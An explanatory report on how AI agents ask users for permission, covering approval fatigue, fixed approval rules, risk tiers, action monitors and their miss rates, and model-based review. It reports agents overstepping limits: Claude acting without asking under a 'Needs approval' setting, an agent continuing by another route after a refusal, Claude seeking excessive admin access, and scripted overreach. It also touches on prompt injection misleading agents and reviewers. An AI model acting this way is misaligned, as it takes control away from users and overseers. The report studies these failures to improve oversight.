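Users already have many approval prompts to answer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

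A developer could follow Microsoft's advice without showing a separate prompt for each part. One screen could list the parts, let the user refuse any of them, and state their combined effect. This would reveal the hidden parts without interrupting the user more often, although people may skim a long list.

A combined summary saves effort only if the software behind it can work out what the agent is doing. Weng built a prototype that reads the actual command and marks it "uninspectable" if it can't determine the effect. Out of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without warning. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable, mostly because their programs weren't on its list of trusted tools. Adding programs to the list would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through.

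The warnings were often uninformative. The prototype identified a specific danger in only 30% of the misuse commands and marked another 60% as uninspectable. A reviewer would have little reason to refuse a command because of that label, since it was even more common on normal commands. This comparison is rough because the two collections contain different kinds of commands.

The ledger's monitor was more accurate on a much narrower set of tasks. The volunteers in the experiment saw correct statements, but a real monitor will sometimes be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately and found that it identified 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It identified 86% of cumulative violations when the records were complete, but 64% when some of the agent's activity was missing.

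Reviewers may trust a summary that omits the danger more than they would trust a bare log. If they approved every harmful request that the monitor failed to identify and 24.2% of the harmful requests it did identify, the unsafe approval rate would be about 32% at the monitor's overall accuracy, almost the same as with the log. This is a pessimistic case, because the interface would show some of the failures as gaps in the evidence, and a careful reviewer might refuse those requests. Hossain and colleagues propose showing people deliberately wrong summaries to measure how often they catch the mistakes.

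## When should a person be asked?

Microsoft advises developers to set fixed rules that make software ask a person before an agent does something that is hard to undo or could affect many people. Software practitioners say they use much the same threshold. But asking at the right moment doesn't guarantee a good answer. In an experiment with 113 people, those who set their own rules mostly chose to be asked, and then approved two thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. Anthropic now has a model review most actions instead of a person, while some researchers argue that people are indispensable.

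### Fixed rules

Microsoft's 2026 update calls for "deterministic HitL invocation", meaning that the same action always triggers the same approval step. Microsoft explains in its post on defence in depth that developers should write the triggers in ordinary code. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, enforces them and can stop the agent partway through a task. For example, if every email to an address outside the company needs approval, the orchestrator only has to compare the recipient's address with the company's own. The approval request will appear even if hidden instructions lead the agent's model to classify the email as harmless.

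Bryan and colleagues already recommended safeguards of this kind in the 2025 taxonomy, and warned that developers would have to balance them against the value of letting an agent act freely.

Products don't always follow this advice. Michael and Roesner set permissions in Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes acted without asking. Once it created an email draft, and when asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that a model was deciding when to ask, although they couldn't inspect the software. A draft does little harm, but while they could block the tool, they found no setting that would make Claude ask every time.

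A fixed rule also depends on knowing what kind of action the agent is about to take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built software in which a language model sorts tools into categories, such as deleting or spending, from their descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of tools stopped unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Developers can avoid relying on the model's judgement for the most dangerous tools by labelling them by hand.

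### Stricter approval for riskier actions

Microsoft recommends tiers of approval based on how easily someone could reverse an action and on its "blast radius", meaning how much it would affect if it went wrong. It doesn't say which actions belong in which tier, but three examples show how this could work:

- **Reading a file** changes nothing, so the agent could usually do it without asking.
- **Emailing a colleague** is hard to take back but normally affects few people. One prompt showing the recipient, text and attachments may be enough.
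- **Deleting a database** could stop a whole business and may be permanent. It could require a detailed review, perhaps by a second person who didn't start the task.

Microsoft's *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk*, a guidance page for organisations, sets a simpler threshold, calling for human approval of all "high-risk or irreversible actions". It also tells developers to give users a reliable way to pause or stop the agent.

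The type of action is only a rough guide to the right tier. An agent that reads a payroll file may later leak it, and nobody can undo a leak. Deleting a test database that the company can restore in a minute may matter less than sending one email. A good rule therefore also depends on which file or database the agent would use and whether a backup exists.

Developers can also make an action safer by making it easier to undo. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to reverse the action afterwards. A mail program could hold each message for a minute. Such measures would suit the users in Zhong and colleagues' collection, who often noticed damage to their files as soon as it happened, but they would not help with a leak that the user discovers a week later.

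Tiers don't help against a series of harmless-looking steps. That requires software that keeps track of earlier actions, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger does.

### Unusual numbers of requests

Microsoft also advises developers to monitor the frequency and pattern of an agent's approval requests. A sudden run of requests for the same action may mean that an attacker is trying to wear the user down. The software could then pause the agent instead of showing another prompt.

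Microsoft gives no threshold for the number of prompts, and choosing one is difficult because an ordinary coding session can produce hundreds. Comparing a session with others on similar tasks would probably work better than using one limit for every task. Even a well-chosen limit would miss an attack that needs only one careless approval.

Claude Code already keeps a similar count. According to Anthropic, it goes back to asking the user if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then makes the decisions in sessions where something unusual may be happening, although in Anthropic's own test people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did.

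### What users want from permissions

Software practitioners describe limits that resemble Microsoft's tiers. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The survey also found that 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files and 56% would never give it full administrator rights.

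Practitioners also consider whether they can undo an action. One interviewee was wary of deletion requests and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that approval prompts show whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings when the user can't. Many respondents also wanted help after the agent had acted, and 58% asked for lasting records of what it had done.

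A refusal can also be unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it respected the limits they had tried to set. An agent that finds a safer method after a refusal is doing what most users want, but someone who says "no" may be rejecting the whole idea. The researchers therefore suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out an approach.

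A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. This is a problem for software that learns a user's preferences from past decisions, because a long run of approvals may mean only that the user was tired or in a hurry. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the real share may be higher.

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. They checked whether each proposal required little effort from the user, defined its rules precisely and enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully met all three criteria, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

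The five commercial agents the researchers tested were generally better at letting users change their minds. However, older sessions in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept their access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. The products also tended to offer a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control.

### When users set the rules

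Standing rules seem to solve this problem, because the user decides only once. Yan tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task authorised. For example, the assistant tried to add $12 of travel insurance and to read the user's bank transactions. Yan scripted the overreach, and there was no attacker.

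One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the person. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

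| Design | People | Average prompts | Overreach requests approved | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Automated review with referral | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Users' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model in the second group referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so each one that went ahead had a person's approval. If the software had refused every referred action, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. Yan had told these participants that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and seven of their ten prompts were for overreach, but they still approved nearly half of those seven. Giving people fewer prompts, with a higher share of unwanted actions among them, did not lead to better decisions here.

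People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the person is in the middle of something else. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, the user had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

"Ask" was still an understandable choice, because participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category. Across all categories, however, the 16 "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions as well as 31 overreach actions.

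The experiment can't show why people with their own rules approved more requests. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, leaving more lenient people to answer the rest. This can't explain the whole difference, because even with the actions that rules blocked automatically included in the count, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people approved every action. Setting rules may also have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

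Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan's definition counts as overreach but which a user could easily welcome. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before. Other approvals are harder to explain as a settled preference. Participants had answered questions about similar actions before the task, and those in the rules group later approved 24 of 56 overreach requests of a kind they had said the assistant should never carry out. Practitioners' statements about what they would "never" allow may be equally unreliable.

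Rules didn't clearly save time either. People with rules spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything. The difference could be due to chance. The saving might become worthwhile over weeks of use, since people would set the rules only once.

The study has several weaknesses. It was a simulation lasting about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at risk. The four categories were broad, and people might have chosen "ask" less often if they could have written a rule for one recipient or set a maximum price. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between users' rules and approval of every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between users' rules and automated review did not.

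Assignment was also not fully random. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more only for the rules group because it was small. In the original sample, that group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, so the extra recruits don't explain the result. But only 16 of the 94 people in the original sample were in the rules group, which would be unlikely if each design had an equal chance of selection. More people may have abandoned that version of the study, and those who remained could have differed from people in the other groups.

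### Should a model review instead?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that human participation is indispensable. Its review of 21 agent products as of April 2026 found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions.

They argue that a reviewing model often lacks the information it needs. Someone who tells an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't said which files the agent may open or which risks are acceptable. Some of that information exists only in the user's head, so even a more capable model won't have it. The hidden instructions that mislead the agent may also mislead the reviewing model. A user who limits the agent to one project folder has stated their intention directly, and ordinary software can enforce that limit.

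Users do know things the model doesn't, but that doesn't mean they will use that knowledge when a prompt appears. Yan's participants knew the assistant's tasks and still approved much of the overreach. Wang and colleagues accept that approval works badly at present and suggest, among other things, asking earlier. They cite a study in which letting an agent ask clarifying questions improved its task success by up to 74%. An agent that settles such questions before it starts would interrupt less later, when the user has turned to other work.

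Their appeal to industry practice is weaker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) described an automated review system in March, before the survey's cut-off date. Anthropic presented it as a response to approval fatigue, since users were approving 93% of prompts. Users who wanted fewer interruptions could already turn off the prompts or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to set up.

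In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

A reviewing model can make distinctions that are difficult to write as fixed rules. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewing model caught this because the role gave far more access than the person had requested. A rule requiring approval for every new role would also have caught it, but would have interrupted the user even when Claude chose the right role.

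Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing than its experiment with paid testers. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, but it counted only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. These rates therefore don't measure how often harm occurs in Claude Code as a whole.

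The selection could also distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 manual sessions include 10 with serious harm, that 10,000 automated sessions also include 10, and that the safety systems flag all of these. If they flag 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. This might happen if a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged, because the automated total would then include more sessions in which the reviewer had prevented the harm. The bias could also run in the other direction. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or give the number of sessions in each group.

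Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without review, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. The test also included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether human or automated review is better.

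Automated review also misses some harmful actions, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live production infrastructure themselves. Claude Code applies most of a user's own permission rules before an action reaches the automated reviewer, so a company can require a person's approval for deleting a database and leave routine commands to the model. Wang and colleagues similarly propose approving low-risk actions automatically and prompting the user about high-risk ones. The remaining disagreement is mostly about actions in between, such as the email to a colleague, where the model may have too little information about what the user wants and the user may not read the prompt.
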